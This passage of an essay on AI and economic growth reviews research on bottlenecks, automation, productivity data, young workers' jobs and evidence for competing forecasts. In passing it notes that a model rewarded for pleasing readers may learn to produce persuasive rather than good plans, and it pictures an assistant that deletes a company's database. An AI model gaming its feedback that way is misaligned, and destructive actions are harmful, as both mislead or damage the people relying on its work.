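Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3. If AI did all the work that people can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, the gain would be 50 per cent at 0.5 and just under 20 per cent at 0.3.

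These figures are surprisingly small, partly because the calculation assumes that workers can't change jobs. If everyone whose office work disappeared moved into the remaining human jobs, the number of people in those jobs would double. If they did the work as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, instead of just under 20. Not all accountants would make good electricians or nurses, so the real gain would be smaller. The calculation also leaves out products that don't exist yet and any research the AI might do.

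History suggests that machines add most to growth by taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. Faster looms, for example, add little to growth once cloth is nearly free. A coding agent that becomes a thousand times better at writing code may therefore matter less to the economy than one that learns to do a few ordinary jobs.

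### Two paths for economic growth

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, and new ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from about 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than with constant growth.

If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth starts at about 4 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks.

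The slow path starts just below the threshold for explosive growth. In a simplified version of their condition, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The slow path starts at 1.7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the fast one. Even on the slow path, growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year if the share of tasks left to people kept shrinking towards zero, although this would take centuries.

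The rate of automation is also hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call their "heroic measurement". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. That figure falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives 13 per cent growth by 2040 for the fastest path. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

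Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that the vast majority of weak links must disappear before growth can accelerate much. Jones still accepts that AI will continue to improve rapidly and thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, as Conversable Economist notes in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, contrasts his conclusion with Davidson and colleagues' finding that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks.

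Weak links therefore count most against the view that excelling in a single field, such as software or AI research, would by itself transform the economy. They count less against broad automation, because it removes many weak links at once. But broad automation would have to reach nearly every task to produce the largest gains.

Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even while they slow its benefits, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. Curing a disease takes success at every step from the molecule to the patient, but an attacker may need to find only one weakness. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

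### Narrow and broad capabilities

The models discussed so far mostly treat AI's ability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that it divides into narrow and broad capabilities. Narrow capabilities are the skills that help with improving algorithms and with similar tasks whose results can be checked, while broad capabilities are the skills that most of the economy needs. The core feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so an AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper, and speed up its own development, without getting much better at running a hotel.

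Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they benefit from better algorithms, and on whether that benefit shrinks. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes further improvements arrive 1.2 per cent faster. Algorithms then accelerate, because the figure is above 1. But if each 1 per cent improvement also makes broad capabilities 0.3 per cent less responsive to better algorithms, the figure for broad capabilities is only 0.9 (1.2 minus 0.3). That is below 1, so their progress slows down even as algorithms accelerate.

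The responsiveness might fall because there is too little data on broad skills. A better algorithm helps a model learn more from the examples it has, but if nobody has recorded how an experienced site manager deals with a late delivery, there may be little to learn from. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI could plausibly surpass people at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at much of the world's work.

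A narrow lead might not last, however. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system that optimizes only its benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would ease the data bottleneck, and broad capabilities could then catch up quickly. This is probably the best reason to think a narrow acceleration could matter economically.

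### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect within AI research, described earlier, follow similar arithmetic. If a system needs two processes whose computing costs add up, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency *A* satisfies

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Apart from a constant, this is the two-input production function with an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose AI can improve only the second process, which at first accounts for $90 of every $100 spent. Halving its cost reduces the total from $100 to $55, so overall efficiency rises by 82 per cent. The next four halvings raise efficiency by 69, 53, 36 and 22 per cent. The total cannot fall below the $10 that the first process costs, so improving the second process can make the system at most ten times as efficient.

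The early part of such a spurt could look like the beginning of an explosion to people inside the laboratory. If better models also made each halving come sooner, overall progress might accelerate for a while before the remaining $10 began to dominate. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is compatible with either such a spurt or a longer acceleration.

The outcome depends on whether AI can then improve the other process. A laboratory would have a strong reason to direct its agents to that process, since it would account for nearly all the remaining cost. If they succeeded, one spurt could follow another. Tadepalli describes a model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which AI research resembles picking apples, and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Agents quickly pick the apples on the lower branches, and adding more agents then helps little until they can reach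 higher.

### Test scores and whole projects

Skills do not seem to carry over easily from checkable tasks to ordinary work, so performance on whole jobs may not improve along with test scores. According to Tadepalli, METR has found that the length of software and research tasks leading models can complete doubles every four to seven months. Performance on less tidy work is more mixed, even within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. In a difficult debugging problem, the model first has to find out what is wrong, whereas in an optimisation problem it can check whether its score is improving.

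OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers many kinds of professional work, so it gives better evidence that gains in programming and mathematics carry over to other fields. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as human workers on 74.9 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. A model that was good only at programming and mathematics could hardly have scored so well.

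But doing well on separate, clearly described tasks doesn't mean a model can complete a project. In the Mercor tests described earlier, models did much worse on work with many steps than on one-shot tasks. This suggests that their skills transfer more easily between occupations than from single tasks to whole projects. One early mistake can spoil a project, so a consultant who misunderstands the client at the start may write a report that is competent in most places and still useless.

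Perrett and colleagues criticise tests such as GDPval on other grounds. A model may have seen similar questions and answers in training. An average score also doesn't show whether the model would do as well if it repeated the same task, or whether its failures are minor or disastrous. An assistant that produces three excellent reports and then deletes the company's database has a 75 per cent success rate, the same as one whose fourth report fails because of a minor slip.

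Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Each entrant had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 artificial datasets, without seeing the data first. The organisers had created the datasets, so they knew the right answers. The researchers had Codex write 20 separate programs and compared them with the human entries.

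Three of the programs didn't run. Eight were about as accurate as the middle human entries, but none matched the best, even though the human entries were ten years old. The two worst programs had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations; statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The mistakes in the code were often subtle, such as giving the wrong weight to some of the observations.

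This is good evidence that one impressive answer doesn't guarantee the next, but weaker evidence about whether models can replace experts. The human teams chose which program to enter, while Perrett and colleagues counted every program Codex wrote. An agent that tried its program on made-up data would immediately notice an error of 100 billion standard deviations. Codex 5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's best model, and one statistical problem can't represent professional work in general. Moderate mistakes that look plausible are more worrying, because neither the agent nor its employer has an obvious reason to check them.

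### Why checkable tasks improve first

Developers improve models partly by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing whatever led to success. This is harder when feedback is slow or unclear, as with executive work. A computer can score thousands of versions of a program overnight, but an expert has to read and judge a plan for refurbishing a hotel, and two experts may disagree. If developers reward the model for pleasing its readers, it may learn to write persuasive plans rather than good ones.

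Better training exercises could reduce this gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Some improvements to data can be made only once, such as removing poor text from the initial training material. But developers can keep creating new exercises with AI's help, such as a simulated office with an email inbox, customers and conflicting deadlines. How much this practice helps depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real office, which developers can judge only with information from real offices.

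### Automation that depends on data from work

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build an economic model around this need for information. In their model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it, and firms automate the task once machines become cheaper than people. Data from one task can also help with similar tasks. Records of insurance claims, for example, might help an AI handle warranty claims but would be of little use to a robot surgeon.

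Automation can then be very uneven. A core of closely related tasks may automate quickly, because each produces data that help automate the others. The rest of the economy, which Farboodi and colleagues call the periphery, receives little useful data from the core and still relies on people. Software and other digital work could be such a core, in which case rapid progress there would be a poor guide to when work in hospitals or on building sites will be automated.

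In the long run, however, bottlenecks in this model increase automation. When one task can't easily replace another, people have to keep doing the tasks that machines are bad at, and their work gradually produces the data machines need to learn those tasks. Farboodi and colleagues find that an elasticity of substitution below one eventually leads to almost complete automation. If tasks replace one another easily, production can concentrate where machines already have plenty of data, and the other tasks may never produce enough data for machines to learn them.

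The last tasks take a long time to automate. If the stock of machines and computers is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, the share might halve each time the number of years doubles, so if people did half of all tasks after ten years, they would do a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 40. Machines might be able to do many of the remaining tasks, but people would still do them more cheaply.

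The result changes when the economy can use its output to build more machines. Growth then becomes explosive and wages eventually stagnate, even if tasks are strong complements and data have diminishing returns. Farboodi and colleagues derive this mathematically and don't forecast when it would happen. The delay before automation reaches the periphery depends on how useful data from the core are elsewhere, which nobody has measured across the economy.

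## Whether the effects so far foretell the later ones

The models of bottlenecks depend on quantities that nobody can measure until AI does much more of the world's work. Many people therefore judge the future by what language models have done since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That could badly mislead them if the later effects come from different uses, or from abilities that models don't yet have, rather than being the early effects on a larger scale.

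### The American economy up to 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four staff economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, gives the fullest account of the early effects. It appeared on 12 November 2026, but they did most of the analysis in June, so it mostly misses the effects of newer agents. Most of the table's figures come from 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a news report on the paper.

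| Area | Finding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Use by workers | More than 40% use AI at work, about 10% daily | Surveys up to early 2026 |
| Use by firms | About 20% in the Census Bureau's survey, 58% to 78% in other studies | Surveys available by mid-2026 |
| Investment | Plans for new data centres exceeded $1 trillion, up from almost $300 billion in 2024 | 2025 |
| Prices | A category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by almost 8%, after falling by about 3% a year | 12 months to March 2026 |
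| Jobs | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers | Since large language models came out |
| Productivity | Small effect so far; the recent rise mostly began before generative AI spread | Up to mid-2026 |

The surveys of firms give different results partly because their questions and weighting differ. Suppose a town's only firms are a factory with 900 workers, which uses AI, and nine shops with ten workers each, which don't. Adoption is 10 per cent if we count each firm equally and 91 per cent if we weight firms by number of workers.

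For productivity, the share of working hours in which people use AI matters more than the share of people who use it. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* cites estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, but in slightly less than 6 per cent of working hours. If AI made those hours 20 per cent more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 1.2 per cent, or 0.4 percentage points a year over three years. Realtid gives a similar estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth, between 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points.

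Despite these small effects, Carollo and colleagues think it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition in the labour market is still to come.

### Building data centres and using AI

GDP measures what a country produces, whether or not it turns out to be useful. Suppose an American company spends $20 billion on a data centre, half on imported chips and half on American builders and equipment. Investment rises by $20 billion, statisticians subtract $10 billion for the imports, and GDP rises by $10 billion. Even if the data centre then stood idle, GDP for the year it was built would be the same.

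The use of AI enters GDP in other ways. A household's subscription to a chatbot counts directly as consumption. A law firm's subscription is a cost of producing legal services, so it adds to GDP only if the firm produces more or better services, or if it needs fewer people and those people produce something elsewhere. AI can therefore speed up a country's growth for several years before it makes anyone much more productive.

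Estimates of how much AI investment adds to GDP growth depend heavily on whether they subtract imports. The Richmond Fed attributed nearly 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment, while Capital Economics, a consultancy cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, estimates that it added only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in all of 2025. The periods differ, but imports probably explain much of the gap. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of spending related to data centres goes on imported goods, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) warns that ignoring imports overstates the contribution to growth.

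Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. A company that builds $100 billion of data centres every year raises the level of GDP, but it adds to growth only in the first year. Capital Economics estimates that a fall in AI spending of 10 per cent a year would take about 0.1 percentage points off GDP growth.

AI may raise prices at first and lower them later. Data centres compete with other buyers for memory chips, electricity and copper, and WOKV's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* reports that American smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record. Asianet Newsable's *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation* reports that Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, expects this pressure to ease as suppliers catch up, and wider use of AI to lower production costs later.

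Spending on data centres mainly shows what investors expect from AI. They have more at stake than most forecasters, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously. But investors have also paid for railways and telephone cables that went years without enough customers.

Most firms that use AI build little of it themselves. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. According to Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, extra capital explained only about 15 per cent of the short-run productivity growth the study attributed to AI, because these firms mostly rent AI through subscriptions and cloud services. To learn how AI affects productivity, we therefore have to look at the firms that use it.

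### From a faster task to a larger economy

In experiments, people usually do a task faster with AI. The economist Alex Imas keeps a running review of this research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In one trial he describes, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56 per cent faster. In another study, customer-support staff resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. In three trials with nearly 5,000 developers, those using an AI tool completed 26 per cent more pull requests, changes to a program that a developer submits for approval. A study of firms by He and co-authors found twice as many pull requests.

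Much of this gain does not show up in the national accounts, partly because coding is only one part of a developer's job. Some of the extra work is also poor. In the three trials, developers tried to assemble their programs into working software 38 per cent more often, but the success rate fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, so the extra releases may have done little for productivity.

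Publishing shows a similar pattern. According to a study by Reimers and Waldfogel cited in Imas's review, the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. The top 100 monthly releases in a category got no better, although the top 1,000 did. Reimers and Waldfogel still estimate that readers' gain from the book market could eventually rise by 25 to 50 per cent, much less than the number of books did, because more choice helps people find books they like.

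Workers can also keep the gain for themselves. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American firms. One manager complained that staff spent the ten hours a week they saved walking their dogs. The extra free time presumably leaves the staff better off, but GDP doesn't count it.

When economists measure whole firms, the average gain is small. Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent, according to Imas. Their data end in 2024, before agents were in wide use. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Baslandze and colleagues found that American executives were more optimistic,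 reporting gains above 2 per cent in finance and highly skilled services, according to Patria.cz. But measured gains lagged behind the ones executives perceived.

Some economic gains don't show up in the statistics. Soto and colleagues explain that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If an accountant uses AI to serve the same clients for half the fee, and the official price index misses the price cut, her measured output falls by half. This kind of mismeasurement could hide part of AI's effect, but it is hard to see how it could hide a change as large as an industrial revolution.

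### Chains of tasks

Experiments usually measure one task at a time, but most work is a sequence of steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the analysis, somebody has to give it the data and check the result. If AI finds the data, analyses them and drafts the report, the data scientist can check the report instead of each step. Demirer and colleagues call consecutive steps done by AI an AI chain.

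Having AI do several steps in a row reduces checking but requires reliable AI, because an error at any step can spoil the result. Suppose three steps take a person an hour each. Giving AI an instruction and checking its answer takes 30 minutes, and the person asks again whenever the answer is wrong. If AI gets each step right with probability *p*, a single step takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and a chain of three takes 1/*p*³ attempts. The table shows the average minutes a person spends on all three steps.

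| AI's reliability at each step | By hand | Checking every step | Checking only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 | 225 | 469 |
| 50% | 180 | 180 | 240 |
| 60% | 180 | 150 | 139 |
| 80% | 180 | 113 | 59 |
| 95% | 180 | 95 | 35 |

Raising an AI's reliability from 40 to 50 per cent saves no time, because doing the work by hand is still at least as quick, but raising it from 60 to 80 per cent cuts the time by more than half. Someone who saw only the first improvement might conclude that better AI makes no difference.

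Once checking only the end becomes the best method, at about 58 per cent in this example, two of the three checks disappear. This also changes the job, since a firm that employed a specialist for each step may now need one person to oversee all three. Demirer and colleagues argue that firms can therefore see little change from better AI for long periods, then abrupt changes in jobs and wages. They offer this as an explanation of the productivity J-curve.

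They also find some evidence that chains exist. Steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring ones. When the steps that suit AI are scattered through a job, AI does fewer of them. For instance, a lecturer can hand over a whole block of preparation, whereas a tutor has to respond to the student between steps. However, a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and the evidence doesn't show that any firm has crossed a threshold and changed abruptly.

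Under the model, it is risky to extend today's gains in a straight line, but a jump isn't guaranteed. If a job has many steps that need a person scattered throughout it, better AI may bring only a series of small savings.

### What better models add

If later effects come from better models, it matters how quickly the gains grow as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did tasks from their profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract with a supplier, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals judged the answers, and participants received $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if it was good.

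People with access to any model earned 81 per cent more base pay per minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Newer models helped more, with each year of progress cutting the time people needed by about 8 per cent.

At that rate, the time a task takes halves about every eight years, while the length of software tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every few months. So a much more capable model makes a person who uses it as an assistant only somewhat faster, presumably because the person still has to read, decide and write.

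Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain to greater computing power in training and the rest to better algorithms. This split is uncertain, because the estimated effect of computing power was not statistically significant. The trial also found smaller gains on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Each year of model progress cut the time these tasks took by about 5 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 11 per cent for analysis and writing. But participants could use the models only as chatbots with limited tools, so this result is weak evidence about agents that can operate the software themselves.

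More surprisingly, people working with AI produced work of about the same quality however good their model was. Their average grade was about 4.3, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. When models did the analysis and writing tasks alone, a tenfold increase in training compute raised their grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. People improved the answers of weak models but made those of the best models worse.

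This is the best evidence so far that the effects of AI assistance may not foretell the effects of automation. On these tasks, an employer who gave everyone a better model would have gained some speed and no quality, while one who sent out the best model's answers unedited would have gained a lot of both. But the tasks were clearly described and took people only about 26 minutes on average, and the answers were graded by experts but had no consequences for anyone. Models do much worse on long projects.

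Merali also extends the yearly gain over a decade and estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 per cent. The calculation uses Acemoglu's formula, but it enters a 175 per cent increase in workers' productivity where the formula requires a cost saving. An increase of that size cuts the cost of the work by 64 per cent, and with 64 per cent entered instead, the formula gives a gain of about 7 per cent. The calculation also assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI on every task it can affect. If they use it on only 23 per cent of those tasks, as Acemoglu assumed, the gain falls below 2 per cent. That is far from transformative, though still more than twice Acemoglu's own result.

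### Young workers in exposed jobs

The 16 per cent fall in young people's employment comes from a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The study compares young workers in occupations that AI can affect, such as programming, with older workers in the same occupations and with workers in less exposed ones. The title of their August 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement", but the update puts the gap at 19 per cent.

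These comparisons rule out some other explanations. A general recession would also have hurt young people in jobs that AI can't do, and a collapse in demand for software would also have hurt experienced programmers. Any other explanation has to account for why the harm was concentrated among young people in jobs exposed to AI.

A hiring freeze in the technology industry could also reduce the number of young workers first, because when a company stops hiring but dismisses nobody, its junior staff grow older and no one replaces them. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that American job creation was near zero in 2025. Interest rates are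 a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still growing four years later, but weak hiring could have prolonged it.

Other studies find little effect on jobs. Aldasoro and colleagues found no short-run fall in employment at European firms that adopted AI, and workers there earned higher wages. Imas mentions studies that find no change in hours or earnings among people who use AI. According to 金融界, firms told the New York Fed that they were retraining affected workers more often than laying them off.

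The two sets of findings are compatible. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of all workers, a 16 per cent fall in their employment removes about 0.3 per cent of all jobs, which is hard to see in national figures. Anthropic's interviews suggest how employment could fall without many dismissals. Only two of the 58 firms had eliminated a role and laid somebody off because of automation, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI.

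Nine of the firms had cut contractors, and one financial company had dismissed well over a hundred abroad. American employment figures would not include those losses. The interviews are suggestive at best, since all the firms were Anthropic's customers and the researchers did not choose them at random. Still, tasks that a firm could describe clearly enough to send abroad are plausible early candidates for automation.

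The share of national income going to wages and salaries has also fallen, reaching a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Barr in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. The decline was especially steep over the past year, which would fit a technology that benefits owners more than workers. But it began in 2001, and Barr accepts that some of it reflects measurement problems.

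### The disputed rise in productivity

Imas at first concluded that the gains seen in experiments had not yet reached the national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to American productivity figures, and wrote that they were showing signs of gains from AI, though he added that this was not the final word.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the take-off was now visible in the figures, and Jason Furman, a fellow economist who had been sceptical, came to agree. By Furman's calculation, labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent over the latest year and by an average of 2.2 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025. The 2.2 per cent rate is the second highest for a business cycle since 1973, after the dotcom boom, but only average for the period since the Second World War.

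Part of Brynjolfsson's case was that statisticians had revised the number of American payroll jobs down by about 403,000, while output remained strong. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the total, so the revision alone raises measured output per worker by about the same proportion. It improves the figures but doesn't show what caused the growth.

Carollo and colleagues think instead that the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that the trends in more and less exposed industries have been fairly steady. If AI had caused the recent rise, we would expect the exposed industries to be pulling further ahead.

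GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a fund manager's note, offers a different sceptical explanation for the 2.9 per cent growth in productivity in the year to the first quarter of 2026. It attributes this mostly to weak job growth and to AI investment, which raises output without needing much labour. Weak job growth explains little, because more output from about the same number of workers is what productivity growth means. AI investment can't explain much either. If it added 0.3 points to growth and required no workers, it would directly account for only 0.3 of the 2.9 points.

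The sceptics have the better case on timing, since AI can't have started a rise that began before many firms used it. But AI could be helping to sustain it. If AI now adds 0.25 to 0.5 points a year, Imas is right that it has begun to matter, and Carollo and colleagues are right that it doesn't explain most of the growth.

### Small effects before a threshold

The small effects so far are what people who expect slow diffusion predicted, but they are also roughly what the other views imply for 2026. If the largest gains require agents that can run organisations or replace whole jobs, those gains will not appear while agents are too unreliable to do so. If the effects come first in AI research, most of the early change will happen inside a few laboratories, as METR's findings about Anthropic suggest. And a drug that AI helped to design last year is unlikely to have reached patients yet.

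An observation favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. Suppose small effects by late 2026 had a 90 per cent chance under a theory of slow diffusion and an 80 per cent chance under a theory of rapid automation. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after four years of modest productivity figures, put the chance of slow diffusion at about 53 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent they started with.

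This gives neither side much support, because both views are hard to disprove. If a theory predicts an enormous change after some threshold but never says where the threshold is, no number of disappointing years can refute it. Supporters of the diffusion view can likewise attribute almost any delay to firms that have not yet reorganised.

How firms respond to the same models is more informative. Realtid reports that economists at the San Francisco Fed see few signs so far of the thorough reorganisation that earlier technologies required. In the European study, an extra percentage point of spending on training was associated with a productivity gain 5.9 points larger, so what firms do besides adopting the technology seems to matter a great deal. In Anthropic's interviews, the firms that seemed to benefit most had given people wider responsibilities, so that one person or a small team could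 handle a whole process. Their developers also helped to design products and talked to customers.

In the interviews, six start-ups built around AI estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times as many employees. Older firms can buy the same models but mostly report much smaller gains. If the start-ups are even roughly right, the difference must come largely from how firms organise work or what kind of work they do. That supports the diffusion view's explanation of why the effects have been small, but it also suggests that they could become much larger without further progress in AI. However, the estimates are guesses by six enthusiastic customers, and a new company, unlike a hospital or a railway, can choose a business that suits AI.

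## What evidence would tell the views apart

All five views are consistent with small effects by 2026, so those effects are weak evidence for any one of them. The order in which larger changes arrive should be more informative. For example, if large numbers of office jobs disappeared while AI models kept improving at their old pace, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that the first large effects will be in AI research.

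| View | Should appear first | Should appear only later | Would count against it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive capacity | Abrupt growth of firms with very few staff | Agents running large organisations | Agents that complete long projects reliably, in firms that change little | AI start-ups employ about 25% fewer people than comparable firms |
| AI research | Faster AI progress without faster growth in staff or computing power | Rapid change outside AI companies | Progress that stalls once computing power stops growing | Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025; inputs still growing |
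| Science at large | More confirmed discoveries, starting in digital fields | New medicines and materials in wide use | Many more papers but no more discoveries that work | Fast progress in mathematics; scientists report saving about seven hours a week |
| Broad automation | Job losses and rising output in many ordinary occupations | A surge in science and explosive growth | A scientific surge while ordinary work changes little | Fewer young workers in exposed jobs; little sign of wider losses |
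| Slow diffusion | Modest gains despite much stronger models | Large gains after decades of reorganisation | A productivity jump across many industries within a few years | AI adds perhaps 0.25 to 0.5 points a year to productivity growth |

### AI progress without more computers

The best evidence for the AI-research view would be models improving faster while laboratories' staff and computing power stayed the same and the job market changed little. Broad automation couldn't easily explain that, because its feedback loop depends on revenue that pays for more chips, which are used to build better models. But laboratories have kept hiring people and buying chips, so gains from more computing power are easy to mistake for gains from better research.

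Researchers usually estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency by taking the rise in a model's capabilities, subtracting what the extra training compute explains, and crediting the rest to better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory's best model gains 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a year. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, a 4.5-fold increase in training compute would explain about ten of those points, and the other seven would mean that algorithms had become three times as efficient. An outsider who thought compute had only doubled would credit algorithms with nearly a sevenfold gain in efficiency. Estimates of the compute used for models since 2024 are uncertain, so an error of this size is quite possible.

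A long shortage of chips or electricity would be a natural experiment. If progress kept its pace for a year or two after the computing power used for training stopped growing, better research would have to be responsible. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power for training to use them. In that case, the shortage would soon stop progress.

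METR has also asked forecasters about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8 per cent chance. An acceleration that large would be hard to attribute to chips alone.

Test scores can mislead too, because developers can train a model on tasks like those in the test. Testing models on unpublished problems or whole projects would expose this. Self-reported figures are even less reliable, as the gap between Anthropic's staff polls and its measured pace showed. Little change in the job market does little by itself to tell the views apart, since we would also expect it if the technology spreads slowly.

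### Job losses before discoveries

If large waves of job losses came before any surge in medicine or technology, as Erdil and Barnett predicted, that would be strong evidence for the broad automation view over the views that expect research to change first.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI also expected models to improve mainly because companies used more computing power, and much less because of better research. METR's finding that extra training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration counts against this, though it concerns only one company.

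Employment figures can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. In a recession, firms employ fewer accountants because their clients want less accounting. If AI is replacing accountants, their number should fall while clients get at least as much accounting as before, probably at lower prices. A boom in data-centre building can hide such losses for a few years, because electricians find work while office staff lose it. Employment and output in each occupation are therefore more useful than the national unemployment rate.

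### Mathematics and laboratory science

If mathematics and computing advanced rapidly for years while biology and chemistry kept their old pace, the cause could be physical limits, since cells take time to grow whoever designs the experiment. The cause could also be that models learn best from work a computer can check, in which case better training might close the gap without faster experiments.

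Comparing economic history with protein design could help separate these explanations. Economic history needs no laboratory, but experts take a long time to judge whether an argument is good and often disagree. Testing whether a protein binds to its target is physical work, but it gives a fairly quick and clear answer. AI should therefore speed up economic history first if physical limits matter most, and protein design first if the difficulty of checking results matters most. Claude's success with 14 of 15 protein targets is weak evidence that checking matters more, at least for early steps.

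Counts of papers or candidate drugs would exaggerate the gains, because AI makes both easy to produce. The share of candidates that succeed in human trials is a better measure, but it takes years to change. A lack of new AI-designed medicines would therefore be weak evidence against the science view in 2028 but strong evidence in 2040.

### Tiny firms and slow productivity growth

If agents acquired executive capacity, some firms with very few staff should grow abruptly, especially if agents also passed the coordination threshold in Imas and colleagues' model. A small staff alone isn't evidence of executive capacity in agents, because WhatsApp had only about 55 employees, and no such agents, when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014.

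A firm can also look tiny because other firms do its work. If ten people run a company with $50 million in sales but pay $48 million to suppliers and contractors, they add only $200,000 of value each, which isn't remarkable. Better tests are how much value a firm adds per person and whether its AI agents decide what it should do or only carry out instructions.

Slow and steady productivity growth would support the diffusion view only if models had become much stronger over the same period. If agents fail at a job in careful trials, that failure is enough to explain why few firms use them. If they do the job well in trials year after year and most firms still don't use them, the obstacle must lie in the firms, their customers or the law.

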